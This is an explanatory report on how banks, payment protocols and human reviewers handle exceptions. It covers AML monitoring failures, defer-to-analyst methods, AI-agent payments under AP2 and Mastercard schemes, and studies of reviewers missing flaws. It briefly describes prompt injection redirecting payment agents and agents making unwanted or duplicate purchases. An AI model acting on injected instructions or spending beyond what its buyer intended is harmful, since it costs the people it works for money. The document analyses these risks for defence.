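While U.S. Bank suppressed alerts after creating them, TD Bank avoided most alerts by leaving whole types of transaction out of its monitoring. From about 2011, it didn't screen domestic electronic transfers through the clearing system that American companies use for wages and bills, most cheques, or transfers between its own accounts. As a result, between January 2018 and April 2024 the software never examined 14.6 billion transactions worth $18.3 trillion, or 92% of the bank's transactions by number and 74% by value.

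The bank had some basis for this choice. The transactions it screened were larger, averaging about $5,000 by these figures, compared with about $1,250 for the rest. Many of the unscreened transactions, such as wages, were also low-risk. But the bank made this decision in 2008 and never systematically reviewed it, even though it raised its own risk rating for domestic transfers in 2012, largely because nobody was monitoring them.

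Senior managers expected every department's budget to stay the same from year to year, which the bank called a "flat cost paradigm". The bank spent less on its American anti-money-laundering programme in 2021 than in 2018, while its profits rose by about 26%. If the unscreened transactions had produced alerts at the same rate as the screened ones, there would have been about twelve times as many alerts. The increase would probably have been less than that because the unscreened payments were smaller, but no team with a flat budget could have reviewed even twice as many alerts.

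The budget also shaped the rules for the transactions that the bank did screen. The bank introduced no new scenarios from 2014 until late 2022 and removed at least nine. For transactions with high-risk countries, managers approved changes to thresholds only if they would not increase the number of false alarms. Under such a policy, a bank can't lower a threshold that misses too many suspicious transactions if doing so would add false alarms.

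Some of the old scenarios produced too many alerts, and others produced almost none. In 2019, a consultant found that outdated settings produced so many alerts that analysts had less time for high-risk customers. In 2020, the bank added Zelle, a service for payments between individuals, to two scenarios designed for wire transfers. These flagged a personal account only if it received more than $10,000 or sent more than $9,000 within five days. Because the bank's customers could move no more than $10,000 through Zelle in thirty days, Zelle payments alone could almost never trigger either scenario. The bank nevertheless told the OCC that it was monitoring Zelle.

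Below-threshold testing wouldn't have revealed most of this. A transaction the software never examines has no score, so it can't be just below the threshold. A bank can find such gaps only by comparing everything it processes with what it screens, or by auditing a random sample of all transactions, which takes far more work.

TD Bank had largely given up below-threshold testing too. In February 2018, another American bank settled a criminal case that was partly about ending such tests. The U.S. Department of Justice doesn't name the bank, but the date and facts match U.S. Bank. A TD Bank executive told a committee that her bank, by contrast, tested below the threshold of every scenario, but from 2018 to 2022 it did so for only one of about forty scenarios.

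Three money-laundering networks moved about $670 million through the bank. The largest, led by a man whom employees knew as David, deposited cash in other people's accounts, sometimes more than a million dollars in a day. In 2011 the bank switched off several alert scenarios for large cash deposits by businesses, intending to adjust them, but it didn't restore them until late 2022. As a result, hundreds of millions of dollars from two of the networks triggered no alert.

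But people hardly needed software to detect David's activity. Store managers complained about it to one another and to their superiors. Throughout 2020, an executive received regular reports in which his companies stood out for the sums they withdrew as bank cheques. She didn't read the reports carefully because she assumed colleagues were also getting them, but she was the only recipient. A person who receives an exception may still not act on it, especially if they believe someone else is responsible.

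FinCEN fined TD Bank a record $1.3 billion and found that it had failed to report thousands of suspicious transactions worth about $1.5 billion. Both banks had let their resources determine how much suspicious activity they would find. U.S. Bank produced evidence of what it was missing, which was later used against it, while TD Bank's method left less of a record because a payment that no scenario covers doesn't appear in any backlog. A supervisor who looks only at whether analysts keep up with their alerts would misjudge both banks.

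### Giving each case to the right analyst

Even a bank with enough staff has to decide who reviews what. Most methods, known as *learning to defer*, estimate whether a person or the software is more likely to be right about a case. If one analyst is the best at every case, such a method sends her all of them, which doesn't work when she can review only thirty a day.

In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) account for the limit on analysts' workload when assigning cases. Most of them worked at Feedzai, a company that sells fraud-detection software. In their method, DeCCaF, one model estimates how likely each case is to be fraudulent, and therefore how likely the software is to be wrong about it. Another model uses analysts' past decisions to estimate how likely each analyst is to be wrong about each case. A solver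 then assigns the whole batch of cases at once.

Let e_ij be the expected cost if decision-maker j (an analyst or the software) handles case i, which is the chance of an error times what the error would cost. Let A_ij be 1 if j gets the case and 0 otherwise. In simplified form, the solver chooses the assignments that minimise

Σ e_ij × A_ij,

on the conditions that every case goes to exactly one decision-maker and that no analyst gets more cases than her capacity allows.

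Suppose three alerts are waiting and the only free analyst has time for one. The software will decide the other two.

| Case | Cost of a wrong decision | Software's chance of error | Analyst's chance of error | Expected saving if the analyst decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1,000 | 40% | 35% | $50 |
| B | $1,000 | 30% | 10% | $200 |
| C | $10,000 | 10% | 5% | $500 |

If the software decides all three cases, the expected cost is $400 + $300 + $1,000 = $1,700. A system that escalates the case with the lowest confidence would give the analyst case A. She is barely more accurate than the software on that case, so the cost falls only to $1,650. She prevents the most errors on case B, and giving her that one lowers the cost to $1,500. Giving her case C lowers it the most, to $1,200, because an error there is so expensive, even though the software is already right about it nine times out of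 ten.

With several analysts, assigning all the cases together can lower the total expected cost. Suppose Ana and Ben each have time for one case. The first case has an expected cost of $100 with Ana and $120 with Ben, and the second has an expected cost of $100 with Ana and $400 with Ben. A system that assigns cases one at a time to the best person available gives the first to Ana and the second to Ben, for a total of $500. If Ben takes the first and Ana takes the second, the total is $220.

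DeCCaF can learn from ordinary records, in which only one analyst has reviewed each case. Earlier methods for teams generally required every analyst to have judged every training case, which would be too expensive for most banks. DeCCaF also uses a single model for the whole team, so what it learns from one analyst's decisions can improve its estimates for the others.

### How much better assignment saves

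Alves and colleagues tested the method on a public dataset of a million artificial applications to open a bank account, modelled on real ones. About 1.1% were fraudulent. A first model flagged suspicious applications, and DeCCaF divided these about equally among nine analysts and the software. In the main tests, accepting a fraudulent application was assigned a cost of 1 and rejecting an honest one a cost of 0.057, so one missed fraud counted as much as 17 or 18 honest customers turned away. The table gives the average cost per 100 flagged applications.

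| Who decides | First model flags 5% of honest applications | First model flags 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody, all flagged applications are rejected | 4.79 | 5.27 |
| Software alone | 4.58 | 4.01 |
| Analysts and software, random assignment | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Analysts and software, earlier method | 3.63 | 3.55 |
| Analysts and software, DeCCaF | 3.4 | 3.19 |

Alves and colleagues report an average saving of 8.4% across six scenarios with different costs and alert rates, apparently compared with the earlier method. The published averages imply a saving of about 13% compared with random assignment. A bank gets this saving from the same people in the same hours, which is attractive when it can't hire, but it would need a much larger saving to compensate for a doubling of its alerts.

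DeCCaF did no better than random assignment in one scenario, where missing a fraud was almost 90 times as bad as rejecting an honest applicant. The model's estimates of when an analyst would be right were no better than guesses in that scenario. A bank would therefore have to check that it can predict its analysts' errors before relying on the method.

The larger reservation is that all nine analysts were simulated. Alves and colleagues generated the analysts' decisions with a formula in which the chance of an error depends on the features of the application and the first model's score. They also required every analyst to do better, on average, than rejecting everything, so the advantage of including people is partly an assumption. Real analysts may make errors that are harder to predict and, unlike the simulated ones, they get tired.

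The method also measures workload in cases rather than minutes. If it gives the best analyst the hardest cases, she will need longer for each, and thirty a day may be too many. Her error rate will also rise because her cases are harder. Alves and colleagues mention this unfairness and suggest giving every analyst some randomly chosen cases, so that the bank can compare them on equal terms. The same cases would show whether an analyst's strengths have changed since the model was trained.

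DeCCaF suits fraud much better than money laundering, because it requires data on which past decisions were wrong. In a laundering case, the bank usually knows only what the analyst decided. It could treat the investigators' final decisions as correct, but the model would then rate analysts higher for agreeing with the investigators. An analyst who had recognised David's network while everyone else ignored it would have looked like the least reliable person on the team.

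The method also begins after the first model has chosen its alerts. At U.S. Bank, it could have divided the 500 monthly alerts among investigators better, but it would still have missed the suspicious transactions just below the threshold.

### Language models that sort alerts

Analysts spend much of their time collecting information, such as the customer's identity, the source of the money and the details of earlier alerts. Language models can do this quickly, and they can also recommend whether to close the alert. But they may invent a fact or give a plausible reason that played no part in the recommendation. This is a serious problem because banks must be able to justify their decisions to regulators.

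*Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026) proposes an anti-money laundering (AML) system that restricts what the model can do. Software first gathers the bank's guidance, the customer's background, the reason for the alert and the connected transactions. The model must cite this evidence for its claims and list separately what supports suspicion, what contradicts it and what is missing. For the restaurant, it might cite the four deposits of $9,000, note that a caterer could plausibly earn that much during a festival, and list the festival contract as missing.

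The system then changes a detail of the case and runs the model again. If it changes the deposits to $2,000 each, for example, the model should rate the case as less suspicious, and the explanation should no longer mention the $10,000 limit. If the model gives the same recommendation for the same reasons, its explanation probably didn't reflect how it reached the decision. Torres and colleagues conclude that such a system can give analysts practical support while preserving the traceability that the rules require.

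These checks seem useful, particularly the list of missing evidence, which shows the analyst what to look for. But they only test whether the model is consistent and can support its claims. A model that always accepts catering as an explanation for large cash deposits would miss launderers who own catering businesses, but it would still pass because it would cite real evidence and respond sensibly when that evidence changed.

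To find such misses, a bank could check the alerts that its model closes, as U.S. Bank checked transactions below its threshold. Suppose a model had closed 20,000 of the 24,179 alerts from the six-month review, and investigators examined a random 300 of them. If the model had closed alerts at random, about 26 of the 300 should have led to a report. If the investigators found none, the share of closed alerts that should have led to a report would probably be below 1%, which still allows for up to 200 missed reports. At two hours per alert, the audit would take 600 hours, compared with 40,000 hours to investigate all 20,000.

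### What American supervisors now propose

The US regulator FinCEN published a proposed rule on 10 April 2026 that would direct more of banks' attention and resources towards higher-risk customers and activities, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig (2026). FinCEN (2026) says in its summary that, once a bank has properly set up its programme, supervisors could take certain measures against it only for the most serious failures in carrying it out. The OCC and two other agencies made matching proposals in April, and the Federal Reserve followed in July, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). All of these were still proposals in late October.

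The proposed rule also encourages banks to consider machine learning and generative AI. According to Morrison Foerster (2026), a bank that experimented responsibly would face no additional risk of enforcement solely because it had used new technology. This would remove one reason for keeping old scenarios for years, as TD Bank did. It would not excuse a bank whose new software missed suspicious transactions. The duty to monitor for them remains, as National Law Review's *FinCEN’s Proposed CDD Rule* (2026) points out in discussing the current rules on customer checks.

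Under the proposed approach, a bank could more easily defend a higher threshold for pensioners' accounts if it used the time it saved to investigate companies that handle a lot of cash. The bank would still have to allocate limited staff, but it would start from the risk. The authorities would also benefit, because banks have less incentive to report when in doubt if supervisors overlook isolated mistakes. At present, a bank risks a large penalty if it fails to report something suspicious and loses little by reporting something harmless.

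The danger is that a bank could call its monitoring "risk-based" when it has simply limited it to what it can afford. The conduct of U.S. Bank and TD Bank would probably still be a serious failure under the proposed rules, since it lasted for years and senior staff knew about it. A less extreme case would be harder to judge. If a bank raises an alert threshold, tests 100 transactions below it, and finds that 2 are reportable, it can reasonably argue that its analysts are more useful elsewhere. If it has stopped testing, neither the bank nor its supervisor can tell whether the number is 2 or 50.

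## Payments and orders made by AI agents

U.S. Bank and TD Bank screened payments that people had started. Kaushik, of the industry body FIDO Alliance, points out that an AI agent can itself decide whether, when and how to pay, based on instructions it received earlier. The agent may therefore pay while the buyer is asleep.

Agents can also make many small purchases that nobody would want to approve one by one. Suppose an agent makes 200 data purchases a day for a company, at €2 each, and a person takes 30 seconds to approve each one. The approvals take 100 minutes a day, so at €30 an hour the company spends €50 on labour to review €400 of purchases.

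AI agents also make fraud harder to detect. Ten purchases in a minute at three in the morning suggest a thief because people sleep and type slowly. But an agent waiting for concert tickets may well buy them at that hour, within a second of their release. A fraud model trained on human customers would flag many legitimate purchases by agents. If the bank changed the model to ignore speed and timing, thieves would be harder to spot.

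### Limits that the buyer signs in advance

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard for purchases by AI agents, in September 2025. In April 2026 it donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance and released version 0.2, which supports purchases when the buyer is not present (Nawrocki, *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*, 2026).

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can yet prevent *prompt injection*, in which hostile text on a web page or elsewhere gives an agent new instructions. The protocol therefore treats every agent as a possible attacker and requires ordinary program code, not a language model, to check each purchase against signed records called *mandates*.

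AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two types. A *checkout mandate* covers what the agent may buy and goes to the merchant. A *payment mandate* covers how much it may pay, to whom and by what means. It goes to the merchant's payment processor and to the *credential provider*, such as a digital wallet that holds the buyer's card. Either type can be open or closed. An open mandate sets limits for a purchase that the agent has yet to find, and a closed mandate authorises one particular basket. (The 2025 version used the names "intent mandate" for the request and "cart mandate" for the basket, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*.)

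### A purchase inside the limits and one outside

In the documentation's sample data, a buyer wants a pair of limited-edition gold trainers. The agent drafts the limits: one pair of this exact product and size, from one named merchant, for at most $200, within the next hour. A *trusted surface*, a screen that no language model may control, shows her the limits. Once she confirms them, for instance with her fingerprint, she can leave. The signed mandates also name the agent's cryptographic key, so no other agent can use them.

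After the buyer leaves, the purchase goes through without anyone asking her anything. The agent finds the trainers for $199, and the merchant signs the basket. The agent then signs two closed mandates. Each contains a *hash* of the signed basket, a short code that would change if anyone altered the price or the product. The hash links the approval, the basket and the payment. The credential provider compares the amount and the merchant with the buyer's limits and releases a payment token for this purchase only. The merchant checks the product against the checkout mandate and collects the money, and the agent gets signed receipts.

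Suppose instead that the merchant adds $12 for delivery. The total is now $211, so the credential provider has to refuse and the merchant never receives a token. The default is refusal, as in Besanson's purchasing rule, but a refusal doesn't automatically send the purchase to the buyer for approval. The agent has to find a cheaper pair or ask her to approve the $211 basket on the trusted surface.

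If the merchant or the credential provider can't tell whether a basket meets one of the buyer's limits, AP2 lets it return an error that brings her back to approve the basket herself. A merchant can also call her back if her request was too vague to match to a product, and her bank can still require its usual confirmation. AP2 has no risk score of its own, and how often the agent must return to her depends mostly on how tightly she set the limits.

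### Bad purchases within the limits

The agent drafts the limits, so they can be wrong if it misunderstands what the buyer wants. In November 2026, Visa tested how well 22 models understood buyers in 15 shopping tasks, such as choosing a television for a customer who doesn't mention all her requirements. Each model tried each task three times, for a total of 990 runs. The models failed 42.8% of the runs, and 54% of the failed runs still ended in a purchase. About 23% of all runs therefore ended in a purchase that the model should not have made.

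This probably overstates the share of unsuitable products, since a run also failed if the model happened to choose a suitable product without learning enough to justify the choice. Visa also sells services for agent payments, and it wrote the tasks so that customers left out information. Still, the same model passed all three attempts on only 34.2% of tasks, so one good purchase doesn't reliably predict another.

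A mandate for one specific product prevents most such mistakes, because the buyer has seen what she will get, but a mandate for any of five televisions under $800 doesn't help if none of the five suits her. She could notice this on the trusted surface, but that is another approval prompt, and Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands in the prompts they were shown.

### Permitted payments that add up

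Suppose the owner of the online shop lets an agent spend up to $200 per payment to reorder packaging whenever stock is low. A fault in the stock count makes the agent place 40 orders of $150 each in one weekend. The owner has spent $6,000, although every payment was within the limit.

AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines two cumulative limits that address this. *Agent recurrence* sets how often the agent may reuse a mandate and, optionally, how many times in all. *Budget* caps the total. If c is the most that one payment may cost, n the number of payments allowed and B the budget, the most that the agent can spend is

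L = min(B, n × c).

A $1,000 budget lowers L from $2,400 to $1,000 when the mandate allows twelve payments of up to $200. With that budget, the packaging agent would have stopped after six orders totaling $900. If the owner lets the agent pay on demand without limiting the number of payments or setting a budget, the mandate does not limit total spending before it expires.

Enforcing a budget, unlike a cap on single payments, requires tracking past spending, and software for this is still immature. FARIGATE, a small vendor whose product checks AP2 mandates, says in its documentation that the product records budget and recurrence limits but doesn't yet enforce them. Dakota, which sells a payment service with its own mandates, reports that customers could once change a limit only by cancelling the mandate and creating another, which reset the running total. An agent that had spent 9,000 of a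 monthly 10,000 and got a new limit of 20,000 could then spend all 20,000. Dakota now carries the total over, so the agent would have 11,000 left.

The AP2 specification could lead developers to set the wrong spending limits. It defines the cap on a single payment in cents, but one of its examples gives the cap as 100.50, and its example budget is 1000.00. A developer who confused cents with dollars would set a limit a hundred times too high or too low.

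Even an accurate count covers only one mandate. If the owner signs five mandates with budgets of $1,000 each, her agents can spend $5,000 without breaking any of them. The obvious remedy is a daily or monthly limit on what all her agents together can spend from the account, which the bank or wallet would have to enforce. Limits on the number of payments are also useful because they reveal a fault sooner. If the packaging agent had needed approval after three orders in a week, the owner would have heard about the problem after $450 in orders.

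The buyer might prefer to limit the number of boxes, but AP2's limit on products applies to one basket at a time. Developers can add new types of limit, but a checker that doesn't recognise a limit's type must treat that limit as failed. This is safe, but the buyer may have to answer more questions.

An agent might also use the same open mandate to approve several baskets at once. AP2 forbids this unless the agent has received a rejection for the previous basket, but it relies on the agent's own software to follow the rule. Credential providers and card networks may reject the duplicates but don't have to. Since the protocol treats agents as possible attackers, it would be more consistent to require credential providers to reject duplicates.

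### Mastercard's scheme

Mastercard's Agent Pay replaces the card number with an *agentic token*, a code that identifies the payment as an agent's and, according to Mastercard, carries the permissions and limits the user set. The merchant and the bank that issued the card both know that an agent is paying, so the bank could compare the payment with other agents' payments instead of people's.

Mastercard and Google also developed Verifiable Intent, a tamper-resistant record of the buyer's verified identity, their instructions and the resulting transaction, according to Mobile ID World's *Mastercard and Google Put Passkeys at the Heart of AI Payments*. Verifiable Intent does much the same job as AP2's linked mandates, and the FIDO Alliance has received both. Mastercard intends it to work on other payment networks too.

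AP2 and Mastercard's agentic tokens differ mainly in who can check the limits. AP2 works with many means of payment and leaves the checks to merchants, wallets and processors, each of which may see only part of an agent's spending. Every payment with an agentic token passes through Mastercard's network, so it is easier to keep a running total there. Eco, another payments company, writes that the network rejects payments outside the user's policy and that users can require confirmation for larger ones. But the network can't count what the same agent spends by bank transfer or with another company's card.

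### How much agents were buying by late 2026

In December 2025, Visa reported hundreds of agent-initiated transactions in controlled pilots. It predicted that "millions" of people would use agents to complete purchases by the 2026 holiday season, according to Small Business Trends' *Visa Leads Push for AI-Powered Shopping as Secure Transactions Take Off*. Eleven months later, companies were still testing such payments through Visa's preparation programme, which had more than 175 card issuers in 45 markets and was adding over 140 merchants, processors and other companies (Visa, 2026).

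Mastercard's chief executive told investors in the autumn that agent payments were in their "early days". Their volume was not yet significant but was growing every week, according to The Paypers' *Mastercard and OpenAI sign agentic commerce partnership*, though Mastercard gave no figure. One of the company's first large deployments of Agent Pay is in Shop Pay, the payment service of the e-commerce company Shopify. Lumar, which assesses how ready websites are for agents, knew of no verified production use of AP2 by an outside company at the end of July (Lumar, 2026).

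It is therefore impossible to calculate from public records how often agents' payments go wrong or how often buyers have to step in. Demand may be weaker than the long lists of partners suggest. In a survey Visa published in September, 72% of American consumers had used an AI assistant, but only 23% trusted AI to handle payments for them.

### A European rule that ties fewer checks to less fraud

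European law requires *strong customer authentication* for most online payments that the customer starts. This check combines two different kinds of proof, such as a password and a phone. Under Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389, a provider may already skip the check on a payment that it judges to be low-risk, but only while its measured fraud rate stays at or below a set level. The level is stricter for larger payments, and this exemption doesn't apply above €500.

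| Payment of up to | Highest fraud rate, cards | Highest fraud rate, credit transfers |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.010% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

The fraud rate is the value of the provider's fraudulent online payments of that type over 90 days, divided by the value of all its online payments of that type, whether or not it checked them. If €500,000 of a provider's €1 billion in online card payments over that period is fraudulent, its rate is 0.05% and it may skip the check on low-risk payments of up to €250. If fraud rises to €700,000 for two quarters in a row, the limit drops to €100 until the rate has recovered for a quarter.

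This is a stricter constraint than any that Meta or U.S. Bank imposed on itself, because a provider that lets too much fraud through has to go back to asking customers to confirm payments. The regulation also lets providers skip the check on payments of up to €30, but only while the payments since the last check total no more than €100 or number no more than five. An agent that bought boxes in €25 lots would soon need its owner to complete a check.

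The rule would need changes to work well for agents. It measures fraud, which victims report, but a purchase that the buyer's own agent made within her limits is probably not fraud, even if she didn't want it. A provider's fraud rate could therefore stay low while unwanted purchases multiplied. Regulators could instead count the agent purchases that buyers return or dispute. The rule also limits the rate of fraud, not the total, so if payments grow tenfold, the amount of fraud allowed does too. And a provider that wants to skip the check must look for abnormal spending patterns, but agents' speed alone may make their spending look abnormal.

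Signing an open mandate also may not count as strong authentication, because European law generally ties the customer's confirmation to a specific amount and payee, and a buyer who approves "at most $200" hasn't seen the final amount.

In November 2025, the European Parliament and the Council reached a provisional agreement on a Payment Services Regulation to replace the current directive. The regulation still had to be formally adopted and new technical standards issued. The values in the table remain in force until the new rules apply.

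### Who bears the loss

Under the current European directive, a customer's payment provider must normally refund a payment that she didn't authorise. If the provider didn't require strong authentication, she bears none of the loss unless she acted fraudulently. Companies that save effort by checking less therefore also pay for most of the unauthorised payments they miss, which gives them an incentive to check that is missing from Catalini and colleagues' model.

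This protection probably doesn't extend to the 40 orders of packaging, because the owner authorised the agent to make such payments. Consumers can return most online purchases within 14 days, but the shop owner doesn't have that right when buying for a business. The right also excludes tickets for events on a fixed date, which are among the purchases Google designed autonomous payments for. In such cases, the buyer would have to rely on the goodwill of the merchant or the agent's provider.

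AP2's signed records help to establish what happened in a disputed purchase. If a merchant sends a product that the checkout mandate didn't allow, the records show that the merchant should have refused the order. But the specification leaves the handling of disputes to others. According to Money.bg's *Visa и Mastercard изграждат платежна инфраструктура*, which cites CNBC, a card dispute normally involves the buyer, the merchant and their two banks, and the AI platform is now a fifth party whose responsibility for errors is unsettled. A platform that doesn't have to pay for unwanted purchases has less reason to prevent them.

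### Agents that order for supermarkets

A company that orders from regular suppliers can put its own staff in charge of the agents. In *Flowr*, Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026) describe one such system, which they tried out with a large supermarket chain. Separate agents forecast demand, monitor stock, draft purchase orders, deal with suppliers and plan deliveries to the stores. When something unusual happens, the system alerts a manager and shows which condition triggered the alert.

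In Flowr, however, managers must explicitly approve every supplier order before it goes out, not only the exceptions. This avoids the risk that a bad order passes unseen, but the work of approval grows with the number of orders. If a chain places 2,000 orders a day and each approval takes two minutes, the approvals take 67 hours a day, the work of more than eight managers. Reviewing only the most unusual 3% would take two hours.

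Bandara and colleagues report that their evaluation showed significantly less manual coordination, a better match between supply and demand across stores, and earlier handling of exceptions. The design also includes other safeguards, such as giving a reason for each choice of supplier and having one model combine the answers that several others propose. The proposing models learn from the same kind of sales and supplier records, so they may all misjudge an event that isn't in those records.

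Less coordination and better-stocked shelves are useful results, but they don't measure how many bad orders managers stop. Attaching a plausible reason to every order could make managers more careful or less. The chain could test this by mixing a few deliberately wrong orders with the real ones, as Anthropic did with commands.

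## How well people judge the cases selected for them

A supermarket manager who reviews only the most unusual 3% of orders has more time for each one, but she may still judge them poorly. The best evidence on how well people judge selected cases comes from medicine, where researchers can find out later which patients were ill.

### A randomised trial in breast screening

In European screening programmes, two radiologists normally read every mammogram (breast X-ray). Radiologists are scarce, so a Swedish trial called MASAI tested whether software could decide which images need a second reader. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes how a computer randomly divided 105,934 women into two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each examination without AI.

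In the other group, a program gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, which were 7.2% of the total. Examinations the program failed to score got the usual two readings. For scores of 8 and above, the program also marked suspicious areas on the image. In both groups, only radiologists could decide to recall a woman for further tests.

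The last row of the table is calculated from rates in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), which reports the trial's final results. An *interval cancer* is one diagnosed after a clear screening result, before the next screening or within two years of the last one.

| | With AI | Two readers, no AI |
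|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | about 82 | about 93 |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers. They didn't do this by recalling women more readily, which would also have raised the number of false alarms.

The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it narrowly did. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, while only about 11 fewer appeared afterwards. The next screening round would probably have found some of the rest, and some might never have made the woman ill. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that the trial measured neither deaths from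 breast cancer nor the treatment of harmless cancers.

The software flagged 655 examinations as extra-high risk. The radiologists were told to recall these women unless the finding was obviously false. They recalled 255 (38.9%) and overruled the software on the other 400. Anthropic's testers, by contrast, approved most of the dangerous commands they saw.

The trial can't show how much of the gain came from sorting, because it changed several things at once. Radiologists had fewer second opinions, but they could see the risk score and, later in the reading, the marks. Hernström and colleagues wanted the score to make radiologists look harder at high-risk images and recall fewer women with low-risk ones. The marks may have helped radiologists find more cancers than they missed by having fewer second readers. A company that copies only the sorting has no reason to expect its reviewers to find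 more faults.

### Why the result transfers only partly

Breast screening is a stable task. All the sites used the same manufacturer's X-ray system, and tumours don't change their appearance to avoid detection. Even so, the program's makers had set the score so that about 10% of examinations would get a 10, and in the trial 7.2% did. A similar error in the other direction would have added about 1,500 second readings. Risk scores for code and payments are used in less stable conditions, because new models come out every few months and thieves adapt.

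People who run screening programmes also know roughly how common the disease is, and most of the cases missed in Sweden appear in its cancer registry within a few years. A bank looking for money laundering doesn't know roughly how common it is and has no such registry to show most of the cases it missed. At Meta, serious faults are usually discovered, but less noticeable ones may not be.

The most important difference is that a radiologist looked at every image in MASAI. The trial tested reducing the number of readers from two to one for low-risk cases, whereas Meta's RADAR reduces it from one to none. A single reader can still catch a cancer that the software scored as low-risk, so MASAI doesn't provide an estimate of how many cancers would be missed if nobody looked.

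### Rare targets are easier to miss

A person who checks mostly harmless items may stop noticing the harmful ones. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) tested this in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*. Volunteers looked for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

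Later experiments by Wolfe's group suggest that when targets are rare, people can still tell them from other objects but demand more evidence before saying yes. They also give up the search sooner. In *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that most of the extra misses disappeared when volunteers could take back an answer, which suggests that many had pressed "no" out of habit. Wolfe's group then found that letting people correct their answers didn't help much with harder, more realistic pictures.

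In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested whether radiologists at a hospital miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the radiologists' ordinary work, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. Six radiologists later read the same 100 images in a single session, where half showed cancer, and missed 12%. Rarity may not explain the whole difference, since nobody's treatment depended on the second session, but the effect clearly extends beyond laboratory volunteers.

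This is partly good news for exception systems, because a filter makes harmful items more common among those that people see. In the first section's example, 1 in 1,000 items is harmful, compared with 1 in 12 alerts. Suppose reviewers get 10,000 items, of which 100 are harmful. At Wolfe's 30% miss rate for 1% prevalence, they catch 70. If a filter reduces the 10,000 items to about 1,000, the miss rate falls to 16%, so the filter could wrongly discard 16 of the 100 harmful items and reviewers would still catch about 70. They would also save 1,500 hours at ten minutes an item.

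The calculation uses miss rates from a search for tools in pictures, and the rates for code or invoices may be quite different. Still, it suggests that a reviewer's detection rate depends on the quality of the filter, so an organisation can't measure the rate once and assume it will last. If agents make fewer mistakes and the threshold stays the same, a larger share of the alerts will be false and reviewers will probably miss more of the true ones. Rarity could also explain some of what happened to Anthropic's testers, though the kind of fatigue Turan models would look much the same.

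### When the software gives the wrong answer

Software that selects a case for review often also suggests how to judge it. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had made 12 of the suggestions wrong. Radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct, regardless of experience. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right about 20% of the time and the most experienced about 45%.

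Experience helped, but even the specialists lost nearly half their accuracy. Warning people may not be enough either. Sánchez reviews a trial in which a model's wrong advice misled doctors trained in AI literacy. He also cautions that the evidence of harm comes from single studies or weak designs, so nobody knows how large or lasting the effect is in ordinary practice.

MASAI's radiologists overruled the software on most of its strongest warnings, which shows that people can resist it. They had advantages that many reviewers of code or payments lack. Eleven of the sixteen read more than 5,000 examinations a year, and they learned from follow-up tests whether the women they had recalled were ill. Hernström and colleagues suggest that this feedback may have improved the radiologists' use of the AI during the trial. Engineers rarely get feedback on a change they approved unless something breaks.

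### Programmers who checked and still missed the fault

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) is the closest experiment to agent oversight. In it, 36 people, most of them intermediate programmers, each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the automatic checks in two, and passed the checks but contained a hidden defect in the other two. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

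Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects with results, or 39%. After 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Confidence was almost as high when they missed a defect as when they fixed one, so a manager couldn't identify the bad reviews by asking reviewers how sure they were.

Most participants made an effort. In one task, the agent had to calculate a customer's balance, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal the error, because the balance should then be zero. Running the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not. The table shows how far participants got.

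| Step reached | Hidden defects, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required test | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence of the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants found and fixed two more defects without a targeted test. In 34 of the 43 failures, nothing they did produced any evidence of the defect. They reran the example, asked the agent to check its own work, or tested for a different problem. Urging people like them to be careful would probably not help much, because they had trouble knowing what to test.

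Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers 57%, though the groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Participants spent nearly twice as long on the tasks where they fixed the defect (10.8 minutes against 5.8), but some of that time must have gone into the repair.

After three tasks, participants saw how well their solutions had done. In the second half they fixed 51% of the hidden defects, up from 28%. Their checks were better targeted, though no more frequent. One participant said that failing a task he had been sure about made him suspect a trap. Practice could explain some of the improvement.

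A visible failure also seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second group, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive.

The tasks were short and little was at stake, and professional reviewers should do better on code they know. But a third of the tasks contained a hidden defect. Such defects are much rarer in most daily work, which should make them harder to notice.

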